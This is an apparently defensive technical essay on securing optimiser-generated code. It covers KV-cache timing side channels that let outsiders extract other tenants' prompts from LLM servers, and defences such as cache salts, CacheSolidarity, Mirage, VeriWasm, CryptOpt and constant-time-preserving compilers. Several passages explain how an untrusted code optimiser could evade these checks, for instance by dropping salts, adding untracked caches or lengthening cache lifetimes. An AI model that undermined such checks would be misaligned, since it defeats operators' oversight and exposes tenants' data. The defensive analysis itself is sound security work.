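An outsider cannot test the same guess 400 times, because the first attempt puts it in the cache. Gu and colleagues give this as one reason they could not extract unknown prompts token by token. They mention an earlier simulated attack that averaged more than 200 measurements per token, but it ran without network delays and cleared the cache between measurements, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

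However, the outsider can wait for a quiet hour. If *d* is 2 and the times are normally distributed, a single request can tell a hit from a miss about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent if *d* is 0.2. Code that passed a check during heavy traffic can therefore leak when traffic is light. The outsider can also combine evidence over several days if the victim keeps sending the same text and the cache discards it in between.

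Traffic has a large effect on real servers too. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured *d* on a vLLM server that was also handling real users' requests, while adding background workers (programs that send a steady stream of other requests). The last column of the table applies the 16/*d*² rule to the results.

| Server | Added background workers | Mean *d* | Samples needed per group |
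|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 0 | 0.78 | 26 |
| One GPU | 2 | 0.21 | 360 |
| One GPU | 8 | 0.08 | 2,400 |
| Two GPUs | 0 | 3.42 | 2 |
| Two GPUs | 4 | 0.51 | 61 |

Most of the fall on one GPU came with the first two workers. The further drop with eight was not statistically clear. The confidence interval for that figure includes zero, so 2,400 is very uncertain. A check with 50 samples per group would have been adequate on this server with no added load, but unreliable under load.

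In a separate experiment, Abu Bakar varied how much of the time the background requests overlapped with the test. With no added load, a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss 65 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 53 per cent at around 60 per cent overlap, then rose to 57 per cent when the overlap was almost continuous. Constant traffic may disturb a comparison less than traffic that starts and stops, because two requests sent one after the other are more likely to meet the same conditions. The figure stayed above chance throughout, and Abu Bakar warns operators not to treat heavy traffic as a defence.

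These results come from a preprint by a single author who tested one language model on one type of GPU and could not control the real users' traffic. With no added load, mean *d* on the same server ranged from 1.13 in one experiment to 0.25 in another, enough to raise the required sample from 13 to 256. Tests on SGLang, another serving system, were inconclusive. The exact numbers may not carry over to other servers, but this variation means an operator needs to measure the noise during each check before deciding how many samples to take.

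The operator has several advantages over an outsider. The harness can run on an otherwise idle server, clear the cache between measurements and use the server's own clock. Even 800 requests are practical if the harness checks only the fastest candidates. If the server delays cache hits to make them look like misses, the harness can test whether the delay works.

Timing tests on an idle server miss some leaks, though. If tenants A and B compete for the same cache memory, B's requests slow down only while A is busy. To detect this, the harness has to generate A's traffic and take enough samples to overcome the noise that the traffic adds.

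## Restricting the form of code so that it can be checked

The timing and isolation checks described so far accept any code the optimiser produces, and often cannot determine whether it passes. An operator can instead let the optimiser use any method but accept its output only in a form that a small, trusted checker can decide. For example, no tool can determine which memory addresses every possible program will access, but the check becomes easy if each address must be a fixed starting point plus a number that the code has just truncated to 32 bits. The Batch Isolation Checker already benefits from a restricted form, because it examines simple data-flow graphs rather than arbitrary programs.

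Some properties, such as the response times of a whole server, are hard to check by restricting the form of the code. The operator can instead enforce them at a boundary the optimiser cannot edit, such as the gateway that all answers pass through.

### Proof-carrying code

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula proposed that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it is safe. The recipient sets a policy, for instance that the program may read only the *n* memory locations starting at address *a*. A small tool on the recipient's side then goes through the machine code and derives a formula whose truth guarantees that every run obeys the policy. If the code reads location *a* + *i* after confirming that *i* is at least 0 and less than *n*, the formula includes

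if 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, then *a* ≤ *a* + *i* < *a* + *n*.

A proof checker confirms, step by step, that the supplied proof establishes the formula.

Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one can be hard, especially for loops, where the supplier has to state a fact that stays true in every iteration. The recipient has to trust the checker, the tool that derives the formula and their model of the machine, but not the supplier. If an optimiser later changes the code, the formula changes too. The old proof then either fails or also proves the new formula, in which case the new code is safe as well. The program needs no extra safety checks while it runs, so the guarantee doesn't slow it down.

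ProofWright divides the work in a similar way, but its language model sometimes failed to find the annotations that the verifier needed. If the code follows a predictable form, the checker can construct the argument without help from the supplier.

### Machine code that stays in its sandbox

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a portable program format that browsers and cloud companies use to run code they don't trust. Fastly, a content-delivery company, runs many customers' Wasm programs in one process. To keep customers isolated from each other, each program must stay within its own area of memory, called a sandbox. A compiler translates the Wasm into machine code, inserts safety checks and then optimises the result. The optimisation can move or remove the checks. In the Lucet compiler, a bug in an optimisation that moves work out of loops let malicious programs read arbitrary memory.

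Proving a whole compiler correct would prevent such bugs, but the proof for CompCert, a C compiler, took 100,000 lines and six person-years. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"; Johnson, Thien and colleagues, 2021) cites these figures and presents VeriWasm, which checks Lucet's output instead.

VeriWasm accepts only code in the form that Lucet produces. It rejects any instruction that Lucet never emits, such as a direct call to the operating system. Each access to the program's main memory must use an address of the form

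base + *x* + *y*,

where *x* and *y* are both below 2³². Since 2³² bytes are 4 GB, the address is always less than 8 GB above the base. Lucet reserves exactly that much for each program, with 4 GB of usable memory followed by 4 GB of guard memory, where any access stops the program. An address in this form cannot reach another customer's data, whatever *x* and *y* are.

VeriWasm therefore only has to track whether each register holds the base, a number below 2³² or something unknown. In these two instructions, `rdi` holds the base:

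```
mov eax, eax
mov rsi, [rdi + rax + 0x48]
```

The first line copies `eax` to itself, which clears the upper half of the 64-bit register `rax` and leaves a number below 2³². VeriWasm marks `rax` as bounded and accepts the read in the second line. If an optimiser deletes the first line because it looks redundant, VeriWasm has no bound for `rax` and rejects the program, even if no test ever produces a large value. Similar analyses cover the stack, global variables and jumps.

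The form still allows optimisation. To call a function through a table, the code must check that the index is within the table, compute the entry's address and load the entry. Lucet's code often computes the address before checking the index, which is safe as long as the check comes before the load. A simple version of VeriWasm raised false alarms about this code, so Johnson and colleagues changed the tool to treat the address as provisional until the code has checked the index.

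Google's earlier Native Client sandbox allowed a narrower form of code. Its compiler had to keep each safety check in the same 32-byte block as the instruction it protected. The verifier needed only one pass through the code, but the compiler could not speed up the code by moving checks out of their blocks or removing them.

Johnson and colleagues used the Coq proof assistant to prove that VeriWasm's analysis never accepts an unsafe program, and the proof exposed cases that their testing had missed. The proof covers a simplified language of 19 instructions, but not the steps that decode real machine code and translate it into that language.

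VeriWasm's developers tried it on two Firefox libraries and 103 customer programs from Fastly, and report that it detects bugs without false alarms. UCSD CNS's *Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (2020), a set of slides on the project, adds that VeriWasm rediscovered bugs in other sandboxing systems. VeriWasm checks about ten functions per second, and took less than three minutes on each Firefox library and six and a half minutes on the median Fastly program. That is too slow to check every candidate in a long search, but fast enough to check the one finally chosen. The check runs once and doesn't slow the program down.

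This is a much better result than the Batch Isolation Checker's, which gave no verdict on most files, but it comes from a closely matched checker and compiler. A language model writing machine code from scratch would have to learn Lucet's patterns before VeriWasm accepted its code. VeriWasm also checks only memory access and control flow, so a sandboxed program could still have a timing leak.

Padding similar to the guard memory could make GPU kernels easier to check. In an earlier example, a kernel added up rows of 1,022 numbers in groups of four, and its last group included two numbers from the next user's row. If the server gives each row 1,024 places and fills the last two with zeros, the last group includes those zeros instead, and the sum is correct. A checker would only need to confirm that every address starts from the right row and adds an offset below 1,024. The padding takes about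 0.2 per cent more memory.

### Random search for cryptographic code

Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most web connections, spends much of its time multiplying and squaring large numbers modulo a prime. Programmers usually write these routines as straight-line code, a sequence of instructions without branches. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combines a random search for faster versions of such code with a checker that has been proved correct.

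The search starts from a program generated by Fiat Cryptography, a system that produces this kind of arithmetic together with a proof of correctness. CryptOpt turns the program into assembly and then makes one random change at a time, either implementing an operation with different instructions or moving an operation to another place in the sequence. It times each new version on the actual processor and keeps the change unless the code became slower. Because the result depends heavily on the starting point, CryptOpt runs several short searches and continues only the best one.

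A separate checker then compares the assembly code with the original program. Like Volta, it runs both on symbols, and it gives each distinct expression a number. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the original computes (*x* + *y*) + *z* and the assembly code computes *z* + (*y* + *x*), the checker writes both as the sum of expressions 0, 1 and 2, in that order, so they get the same number. If all the outputs match, the two programs agree on every input. Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in Coq, so nobody has to trust the search.

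CryptOpt's code for multiplication and squaring ran on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's in tests on nine primes and ten types of processor.

The theorem covers only functional correctness, so protection against timing leaks must come from the form of the code. The search starts from straight-line code and only replaces or reorders the instructions that implement a fixed set of arithmetic operations, so the result has no branches. If it also accesses memory only at fixed offsets from public pointers, it is constant-time.

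An operator could confirm this with a short scan of the finished assembly code. The scan would reject jumps, addresses computed from secret data, and variable-time instructions such as division. Unlike Binsec/Rel, the scan would not have to follow two executions together, because the restricted form guarantees that they match.

### Separate cache namespaces

A model server contains many branches, loops and threads, so it cannot be written in such a simple form. To stop the prefix-cache leak, an operator can instead control which stored results each tenant may reuse, or what each tenant may observe.

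The simplest method uses the cache salt to give each tenant a separate cache namespace. Addagada derives each tenant's salt with HMAC, a hash that nobody can compute without a secret key, so one tenant cannot work out another's salt. This adds one hash per request. In Addagada's simulations, the salt accounted for the whole reduction in the success of three published attacks.

According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates organisations, as Anthropic did until it recently began separating workspaces within them. vLLM added its optional salt after a public disclosure of the leak in 2025.

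An optimiser that is allowed to edit the hash function can drop the salt again. The gateway could prevent this by changing the prompt. For comparison, Pennas and colleagues separated users by adding a user-identifying token to the start of each request. The stored results for every later token depend on that first token, so a server that reused tenant A's results for tenant B would compute B's output incorrectly, which makes separating tenants part of functional correctness. A test with a loose tolerance might still accept the incorrect output, and the extra token may slightly change the model's answers.

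Separate namespaces remove the leak, but they also remove the benefit of sharing. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 30 per cent of prefix reuse was between different users. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separation raised the median time to first token by 44 to 46 per cent on a model with 14 billion parameters, even for public prompts that needed no protection.

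Addagada proposes keeping most of the benefit of sharing by adding the salt to the hash of a later block. Many prompts begin with public text, such as an application's standard instructions, and only the rest is private. If 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are public, the server recomputes only 8 of the 133 blocks, which would retain about 93 per cent of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 public tokens, the figure falls to 63 per cent. These percentages are estimated rather than measured. Someone must also decide where the private text begins, and a salt that starts one block too late leaves the first private field exposed.

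### Blocking reuse after a prefix has been shared

Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity, which separates users only where their prompts have already overlapped. Each cache entry records the user who created it and has a flag that is initially off. When a user's prompt matches entries that someone else created, the server reuses them and flags the last one that matched. After that, users can reuse entries beyond the flagged one only if they created those entries themselves.

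Suppose a support service puts the same long instructions before each customer's name. User 1's prompt contains the name John Doe. User 2 sends the same instructions with a different name, so the server reuses the instructions and flags the last entry of the instructions. If user 3 guesses "John Doe", the server reuses the instructions but recomputes the name, so the correct guess takes as long as a wrong one. User 1 can still reuse the whole prompt.

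Pennas and colleagues prove a limited form of noninterference for this scheme. They consider two cache states that have the same entries, owners and flags and differ only in the data of users other than the attacker. The attacker's request produces the same sequence of hits and misses in both states if the request matches neither the first entry of a prompt nor an unflagged entry.

Each condition leaves a gap. A secret in the first entry has no earlier entry for the server to flag. An attacker who guesses correctly before anyone else has shared the prefix also gets a hit. In four collections of real prompts, between 0.01 and 1.35 per cent had a secret in the first entry, and a language model could guess the secret on the first attempt in another 1.5 to 5 per cent. About 4 per cent of all the prompts stayed unprotected. Pennas and colleagues recommend full separation for absolute security.

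The checks took 0.007 ms per request, and performance stayed within 5 to 10 per cent of unrestricted sharing on average. Most of the performance loss came from harmless prompts that happened to overlap.

To save more time, CacheSolidarity can switch its protection off when cache hits and misses are hard to tell apart. It estimates this from the request rate and prompt length, using timings measured in advance for each model and GPU. Pennas and colleagues suggest settings that often leave protection off in services that need fast responses, reasoning that heavy load already limits attacks. Abu Bakar still found a signal under heavy traffic, which makes that advice risky. An operator would also have to repeat the timings whenever an optimiser changed the server's speed. Because CacheSolidarity is part of vLLM's cache and scheduler, the operator would need to protect that code from the optimiser.

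### Delaying answers at the gateway

Mirage lets tenants share the cache but hides the time this saves from anyone who seems to be guessing. Yan and Zhang added it to the serving system SGLang. For prompts that begin with a prefix marked as private, it works as follows:

1. The gateway hashes everything that comes after the prefix. If this continuation is new, it adds 1 to the user's score for that prefix. The score falls by 0.5 per cent per second.
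2. While the score is no higher than 1, the answer leaves immediately.
3. Once the score exceeds 1, the gateway holds the first token until a slow cache miss would have finished, and delays every later token by the same amount.

Each new name an attacker tries under the same prefix creates a new continuation, but repeating a request does not. Two guesses in quick succession raise the score to 2, and it takes about 138 seconds to fall back to 1, since 0.995¹³⁸ ≈ 0.5. Each authenticated user has a separate score, while all anonymous users share one, so opening new connections doesn't help an attacker.

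The gateway sets the target time at the 97th percentile of recent miss times for prompts of that length, plus a safety margin. It delays any hit or miss that finishes before the target. If it held back only the first token, the next few would arrive with it in a burst, which would reveal the delay. When several guesses arrive together, it also releases the answers in random order, because some servers process the closest match first.

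Yan and Zhang derive a bound on what still leaks. Let δ be the largest difference that any test could find between the first-token times of hits and misses, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). Each delayed request then reveals at most δ bits about whether it was a hit. They also show that

δ ≤ (1 − *q*) + *e* + *s*,

where *q* is the percentile used for the target (0.97), *e* is the error in the estimated distribution of miss times, and *s* is the chance that a hit takes longer than the target. The bound assumes that the gateway recognises the prefix as private, counts all the guesses against it and has already started delaying answers. It also assumes that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first token's time reveals.

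To measure the leak, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish delayed hits from misses. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They convert this score to a δ of about 0.06 (2 × 0.53 − 1). An attacker would need at least 17 delayed requests for each bit.

That figure comes from the smallest of their three models, with 1.8 billion parameters, which leaks only weakly even without the defence. On the 14-billion-parameter model, classifiers that saw the whole token stream scored between 0.56 and 0.63. The same conversion turns 0.63 into a δ of 0.26, or about four requests per bit. Some of this may be noise, because their scoring method never gives less than 0.5. A better classifier could also find a larger leak, so neither figure is an upper limit.

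An attack would not be easy even at the larger figure. An eight-digit account number contains about 27 bits, so by this bound an attacker would need at least 100 delayed requests, and far more if they had to test one number at a time. On the 14-billion-parameter model, three published attacks succeeded in 92, 59 and 69 per cent of cases without a defence, and in at most 0.4 per cent with Mirage. Separate namespaces were about as effective.

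The difference in cost appears when many tenants use the same private prefix. Yan and Zhang measured the time to first token with 64 tenants on an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |
| Separate namespaces | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |

With separate namespaces, the GPU processes the same prefix again for each tenant, and requests queue when it is near full capacity. Mirage's delays take no GPU time. For public prompts, Mirage added less than 1.5 per cent to the median time to first token. In a separate test, a first request under a private prefix took 150 ms, or 418 ms during an attack.

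Yan and Zhang did not test CacheSolidarity, so these figures don't show which system has less overhead. CacheSolidarity uses GPU time to recompute text after a flagged entry, but a blocked guess is a real miss, so there is no disguised hit to detect. Mirage saves that GPU time but leaves a small timing difference. Both allow an attacker one unprotected guess in some circumstances.

A patient attacker could wait for Mirage's score to fall before each new guess. This succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time in a test that reset the score before every guess and kept the victim's entry in the cache. Yan and Zhang consider those conditions unrealistic, because other traffic would normally push the entry out while the attacker waited. But Pennas and colleagues list cache lifetimes of 5 to 60 minutes for OpenAI, up to 30 days for Google's cloud service and no fixed limit for vLLM. A code optimiser might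 also keep entries for longer to raise the hit rate, which would weaken this defence without any change to the gateway. The operator can prevent this attack by delaying the first request too, but every request under a private prefix would then take about 417 ms.

### Fast code outside the form and leaks inside the boundary

Requiring code to take a narrow form excludes some fast code. Kuepper and colleagues ran CryptOpt's search on C code from Bitcoin's cryptographic library and produced code 4 per cent faster than the library's hand-written assembly. They couldn't verify it, because their checker needs a matching Fiat Cryptography program and none existed. An operator who required verification would have had to give up that speedup. The loss could be more serious for a model server, where the gains are often larger.

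When a form excludes useful code, engineers can loosen it, as Johnson and colleagues did to allow reordered safety checks, but they then have to extend the checker and its proof. A form can also leave most of the code unrestricted. VeriWasm, for example, restricts how a program computes addresses and jumps, but not which algorithm it uses. A similar rule for GPU kernels would still allow an algorithm like FlashAttention, as long as each address stayed within the right user's data. Nobody has yet shown how much speed current kernels would lose under such a rule.

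A boundary protects only what crosses it. Mirage's gateway still works if an optimiser builds a second cache elsewhere in the server, which defeated the read-only key function, because it delays the answers whatever made them fast. But it doesn't change their content, so a leak through a shared quantisation scale would remain. Yan and Zhang exclude leaks through the model's output or the number of tokens. An operator could add a boundary closer to the data, like GIFT's trusted program. That program doesn't cover timing, so the two boundaries would complement each other.

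The gateway also relies on SGLang's scheduler, which the optimiser may have changed, to identify which requests were misses. If the optimiser adds a cache that the scheduler doesn't track, hits in that cache count as misses and lower the target time. Setting the target at a high percentile limits this effect. Leaving aside the safety margin, if half of the reported misses are really hits, the target falls only to about the 94th percentile of true misses. If nine in ten are really hits, it falls to the 70th percentile, and the slowest 30 per cent of true misses can be distinguished from hits. To avoid depending on the scheduler, the gateway could regularly send its own random prompts, which no cache would contain, and time the answers.

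## Whether transformations that preserve results also preserve security

A transformation that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged should also leave its security unchanged, provided that "behaviour" includes everything an attacker can observe. Under that definition, a list of approved transformations would preserve even precautions that nobody wrote down, whereas a property check covers only the properties that someone has named. In most optimisers, however, "behaviour" includes only the program's results.

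Ordinary compilers provide a good test of the claim, because they have applied result-preserving transformations to security-critical code for decades.

### A bit mask that becomes a branch

Cryptographic code often has to pick one of two values, *x* or *y*, according to a secret bit. An `if` statement would make the program branch on the secret, so programmers use arithmetic instead:

```
mask = 0 - bit;
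result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

If the bit is 1, the subtraction wraps round and gives a mask of all ones. If it is 0, the mask is all zeros. The operator `&` keeps the ones that two numbers share, `~` flips every bit, and `|` combines two numbers. With the four-bit values *x* = 1100 and *y* = 1010, the code works like this:

| Secret bit | `mask` | `x & mask` | `y & ~mask` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
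| 1 | 1111 | 1100 | 0000 | 1100 (*x*) |
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 1010 | 1010 (*y*) |

The processor executes the same instructions in both cases, so the code is constant-time.

LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, simplifies arithmetic as one of its optimisations. Recent versions can recognise arithmetic that uses a secret bit to choose between *x* and *y*, and replace it with a single `select` instruction, which means "*x* if the bit is 1, otherwise *y*". A later stage implements `select` for the target processor. On x86-64 it can use a conditional move, which needs no branch. On RISC-V, a newer architecture, it sometimes uses a branch that depends on the secret bit.

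The version with the branch returns the same result as the masks for every *x*, *y* and bit, so it would pass a functional test of every input, and a proof that the two versions agree would succeed. The induction behind transformation classes also holds, because both of LLVM's steps preserve results. But the processor now takes a different path for each value of the bit, and an attacker who can measure the difference learns the secret.

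### Eight cryptographic libraries

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for such leaks in eight widely used cryptographic libraries whose developers try to prevent timing leaks in the source code: HACL\*, Libsodium, Botan, BearSSL, BoringSSL, OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS. They compiled these with 9 versions of GCC and 14 of LLVM, at seven optimisation levels, for six processor architectures: x86-64, 32-bit x86, armv7, aarch64, RISC-V and MIPS-32. Testing up to 11 cryptographic algorithms in each of the 6,608 resulting combinations made 44,604 experiments, of which 37,818 finished. The rest failed to compile or ran out of memory.

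Each experiment ran the program eight times in an emulator and recorded its branches and memory addresses. Only the secret key changed between runs, and even the random numbers stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the key. Leaks that were already in the source code were then removed using a list compiled by hand.

Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled, 429 (7.5 per cent) had a branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4 per cent) had a memory access that depended on one. The leaks affected five of the eight libraries: HACL\*, Botan, BearSSL, BoringSSL and Libsodium. The tool flagged 13,341 problems in total, counting many of them more than once. About nine in ten came from two algorithms, RSA in HACL\* and Curve25519 in Botan.

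Researchers had formally verified that HACL\*'s source code was free of such leaks. Even so, LLVM versions 13 to 15 turned one of its mask selections into branches on RISC-V and 32-bit x86, at every optimisation level except the lowest.

Schneider and colleagues found that the compilers introduced leaks in three ways:

- **Simplifying masks.** The compiler replaces mask arithmetic with a branch, or uses the secret to choose which address to read.
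- **Skipping arithmetic.** Botan's AES-GCM code combines a number with a second value that is zero when a secret bit is zero. The operation then changes nothing, so LLVM 15 on RISC-V adds a branch that skips it.
- **Splitting conditions.** The compiler turns one test with several parts into several branches, which reveals which part was true. This was rare, and they saw it only with LLVM.

The branch in Botan's code probably makes it slower, because the operation it skips takes very little time. A better compiler would leave the branch out. But when Schneider and colleagues wrote a function with a division that was sometimes unnecessary, LLVM added a branch to skip it even on x86-64. Division is slow, so the branch that causes this leak also makes the code faster, and an optimiser scored on speed would keep it.

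Every architecture and optimisation level had some leaks, though turning optimisation off reduced them. Leaks were less common on x86-64 and aarch64, perhaps because library developers concentrate on those processors. Newer compilers tended to introduce more, with a jump at LLVM 12, which began simplifying masks more aggressively. Small changes to the source also mattered. In one routine that had compiled safely, moving the mask selection into its own function made compilers introduce a leak. Schneider and colleagues found no way to tell from the source code whether a pattern was safe.

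These percentages don't measure how often deployed software leaks, because the study deliberately included old compilers and unusual combinations. Some of the leaks may also be impossible to exploit. But eight runs can miss a rare difference, and the study ignored instructions whose running time depends on their operands. The results are strong evidence that widely used result-preserving transformations can undo a precaution written into the source code.

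### A key that stays in memory

Optimisation can also put properties other than timing at risk. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives an example in which a function reads a secret key, uses it, and sets the variable to zero before returning. Nothing reads the zero, so the compiler deletes the assignment as a dead store, a write that has no effect on the results. The key stays in memory, where an attacker may find it through a bug elsewhere in the program.

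Researchers have formally proved that removing dead stores is correct, so a transformation class that required a machine-checked correctness proof for every rule could still include dead store removal.

D'Silva and colleagues give further examples of optimisations that have been proved correct but can weaken security. Inlining copies a function's body into the code that calls it. If the function held a password in a local variable, the password may now stay in memory for as long as the calling function runs. Another optimisation moves code earlier, so a program that loads a secret only after checking its privileges can end up loading the secret first and clearing it if the check fails.

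In a third example, a programmer makes two branches take equally long by giving both the same amount of arithmetic. One branch computes the same expression three times, so the compiler changes it to compute the expression once and multiply by three. That branch is now faster, and the running time reveals which one the program took.

D'Silva and colleagues trace these failures to the model used in the proofs. It covers the program's variables, call stack and allocated memory, but not how long instructions take or what remains in memory after a function returns. They define a function *obs*, which extracts from each run whatever an observer can see, and call a compiler correct if the original and compiled programs can produce exactly the same observations. Deleting the instruction that overwrites the key with zero is correct if *obs* extracts only results, but incorrect if it also extracts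 the memory left behind, because the original program leaves a zero there and the compiled program leaves the key.

The language's rules can also let a compiler remove a protection. The C standard doesn't define what happens when adding or multiplying signed integers gives a number that is too large. A compiler may therefore assume this never happens and delete the programmer's check for it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Silent Bugs Matter* that people disagree about who is to blame for such bugs. Compiler developers expect programmers to know the standard, while programmers assume their code will stay secure.

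Programmers often try to hide the purpose of security code from the compiler. One trick is to put the function that erases memory in a separate file, so that the compiler cannot detect that a call to it only writes zeros. *The Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography* (Shivarpatna Venkatesh, Bhat Handadi and Mory, 2019) points out that this is unreliable with link-time optimisation, which examines all the files together. Other programmers write the sensitive part in assembly language inside the C code. *Fun with flags* (2025) warns that future compilers may optimise that too, as at least one already has.

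Checking for this leak afterwards is harder than checking that the results are unchanged. In *Securing a Compiler Transformation* (2016), Deng and Namjoshi prove that no algorithm can always decide whether removing dead stores has introduced a new leak. Even for programs with a finite number of states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which almost certainly rules out an efficient method. Checking that the removal preserved the results takes only polynomial time. Deng and Namjoshi therefore design a version of the transformation that never introduces a new leak. It runs in polynomial time, but it keeps some stores that it could safely have removed.

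### Why a correct refinement can leak

A specification usually leaves some choices open, and an implementation settles them. The implementation refines the specification if its possible traces are a subset of those the specification allows. So if every trace the specification allows satisfies a rule about single runs, every trace of the implementation does too.

This argument can fail for a rule that compares runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system with a secret bit *h* that may output 0, 1 or *h*. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. One refinement always outputs *h*:

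| Secret bit | Outputs the specification allows | Output of the refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The specification allows every output of the refinement, so the refinement is correct. But anyone who sees the output now knows the secret.

A model server's specification might similarly allow it to process waiting requests in any order. An optimiser could reduce the average delay by making the server process requests with similar prompts together. The specification allows this, but tenant B's place in the queue, and so B's waiting time, could now depend on what tenant A has sent.

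Clarkson and Schneider also show that refinement preserves any policy that still holds after some traces are removed. This includes every 2-safety policy, because if no pair of traces in a set breaks the policy, removing traces cannot create a pair that does. An operator could therefore require that tenant B's own requests fully determine what B observes. The specification would then leave no choice that A's data could influence, but the optimiser could no longer reorder requests in ways that tenants can detect.

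The mask example fails for a different reason. The source code leaves no choice open, and the compiled program's behaviours aren't a subset of the original's once the traces include branches. The program counts as a correct refinement only because the comparison leaves branches out. To prove that a transformation preserves security, developers have to compare traces that include everything the attacker can observe, and also prevent secrets from influencing any choice the specification leaves open.

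### Proofs that a compiler preserves constant time

Developers can prove that every transformation in a class preserves constant time as well as results. For a program *P* and an input *x*, let *L*ₚ(*x*) be the list of branches and memory addresses. Suppose a transformation turns *P* into *Q*. It preserves constant time if there is a function *g* such that

*L*_Q(*x*) = *g*(*L*ₚ(*x*)) for every input *x*.

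The function *g* may depend on the program but not on the input. If two secrets give the same list in the original program, *g* maps that list to a single new list, so the secrets also give the same list in the optimised program. The condition also holds for two transformations in sequence, because if the first has the function *g* and the second has *h*, applying *g* and then *h* gives the function for the combination.

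Many ordinary transformations meet this condition. For example, when a processor runs out of registers, the compiler stores some variables in memory. This adds memory accesses, but if the compiler has fixed their positions, *g* can insert them without using the variables' values. The mask transformation does not meet the condition. The original program gives the same list, with no branch, for both values of the secret bit, but the new program gives "taken" for one value and "not taken" for the other, and no function can map the one original list to two different lists.

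The condition would also block the change to the prefix cache if *L* recorded the time to first token, because no function can turn B's constant 400 ms into 100 ms in one case and 400 ms in the other. It would still allow speedups, such as a transformation that cut every miss to 300 ms.

Researchers have proved results of this type for real compilers. *Provably secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2017) develops a general proof method and checks it in Coq. Compiler correctness proofs usually match a run of the compiled program with a run of the source, and the new method extends this to pairs of runs. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) then proves that a modified version of CompCert preserves constant time, reusing as much of CompCert's existing correctness proof as possible.

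Barthe's survey *Formalization of Security* (2026) reports that existing verified compilers mostly preserve constant time, which he considers perhaps surprising. CompCert needed only slight changes, and there is also a proof for Jasmin, a compiler for cryptographic code. So a class of transformations that must preserve constant time as well as results can include much of what an optimising compiler does. *FreeSBee* (2026) builds on this work by removing branches on secrets inside CompCert and relying on the remaining compiler stages to preserve this change.

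Such compilers have had little use outside research. According to Schneider and colleagues, these compilers support fewer processors than GCC and LLVM and produce slower code. The proofs also concern ordinary processors, so an optimiser for GPU kernels would need new proofs.

### Programs that leave choices to the compiler

The equation for constant-time code assumes that a program always does the same thing given the same input. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) extends the idea to programs that leave some choices open. For example, a C program doesn't specify where in memory the compiler puts a temporary buffer. Two runs with the same input can use different addresses, so a harmless program can fail to satisfy the equation.

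Conoly and colleagues instead require that public information be enough to predict everything the program leaks. Suppose a program reads a username *u* and a passphrase *s*, and only the username may leak. There must be one function *f* such that

*L* = *f*(*u*) for every *u* and every *s*.

The function *f* must be the same for every passphrase. Otherwise, a program that leaked the passphrase would pass, because the function for each passphrase could contain that passphrase.

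Choices left to the compiler make this harder. A compiler could place the buffer at one address if a secret bit is 0 and at another if it is 1. Both addresses are allowed, just as both outputs were in Clarkson and Schneider's example, so the simple condition with *g* is not enough. One of Conoly and colleagues' solutions adds an oracle to the definition of the source language. The oracle fixes each choice in advance, so the program becomes deterministic and its leakage can again be a function of public information.

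They used this approach to prove that the compiler for Bedrock2, a language similar to C, preserves constant time in all six stages. Combined with proofs about individual cryptographic routines, this guarantees constant time for their final RISC-V machine code. The guarantee covers only programs that terminate, and it doesn't show that the processor's own timing is safe.

### A new proof for each new property

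A proof that covers only branches and addresses doesn't guarantee that a key is erased. If a compiler deletes the write that clears the key, the address of that write disappears from the list. The function *g* can remove that address too, so the transformation still preserves constant time. To protect the key, *L* must include the values left in memory, and developers must prove every transformation again with the new *L*.

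Researchers have had to do this several times. *Secure Compilation of Constant-Resource Programs* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2021) covers programs whose resource use doesn't depend on secrets, such as the one with two equally long branches. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) covers processors that predict branches. Barthe's survey also describes an extension to Jasmin that overwrites the program's stack before a sensitive function returns, which protects against an attacker who can read that memory afterwards.

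Proving every transformation again would be a lot of work for a large compiler. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (Vu, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by letting the programmer mark values that the compiler has to preserve. For example, the programmer can state that a buffer must contain zeros when the function returns. The system hides from LLVM what happens to that value, so LLVM cannot assume that writing the zeros is useless. This needs almost no changes to LLVM's individual optimisations and is designed to work with future ones. However, the programmer has to mark every protection, and any that are forgotten remain exposed to optimisation.

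### Properties that nobody has named

A property check is also limited to what someone has specified. Binsec/Rel examines machine code, so it could find the branch that LLVM creates from a mask, but only if someone has marked the bit as secret. A constant-time check accepts a program that leaves a key in memory, unless someone has extended the check to cover the memory's final contents.

Transformations that preserve a program's results also preserve every property that depends only on those results, including properties nobody has named. For example, if a server never returns one tenant's text to another, that will still be true after the transformation.

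A class that meets the condition with *g* protects more, because the condition doesn't depend on which inputs are secret. Suppose an engineer marks an access key as secret but forgets the tenant's name. If the original program's branches and addresses don't depend on the name, those of the optimised program won't either. Binsec/Rel would treat the name as public and accept a new branch that depends on it.

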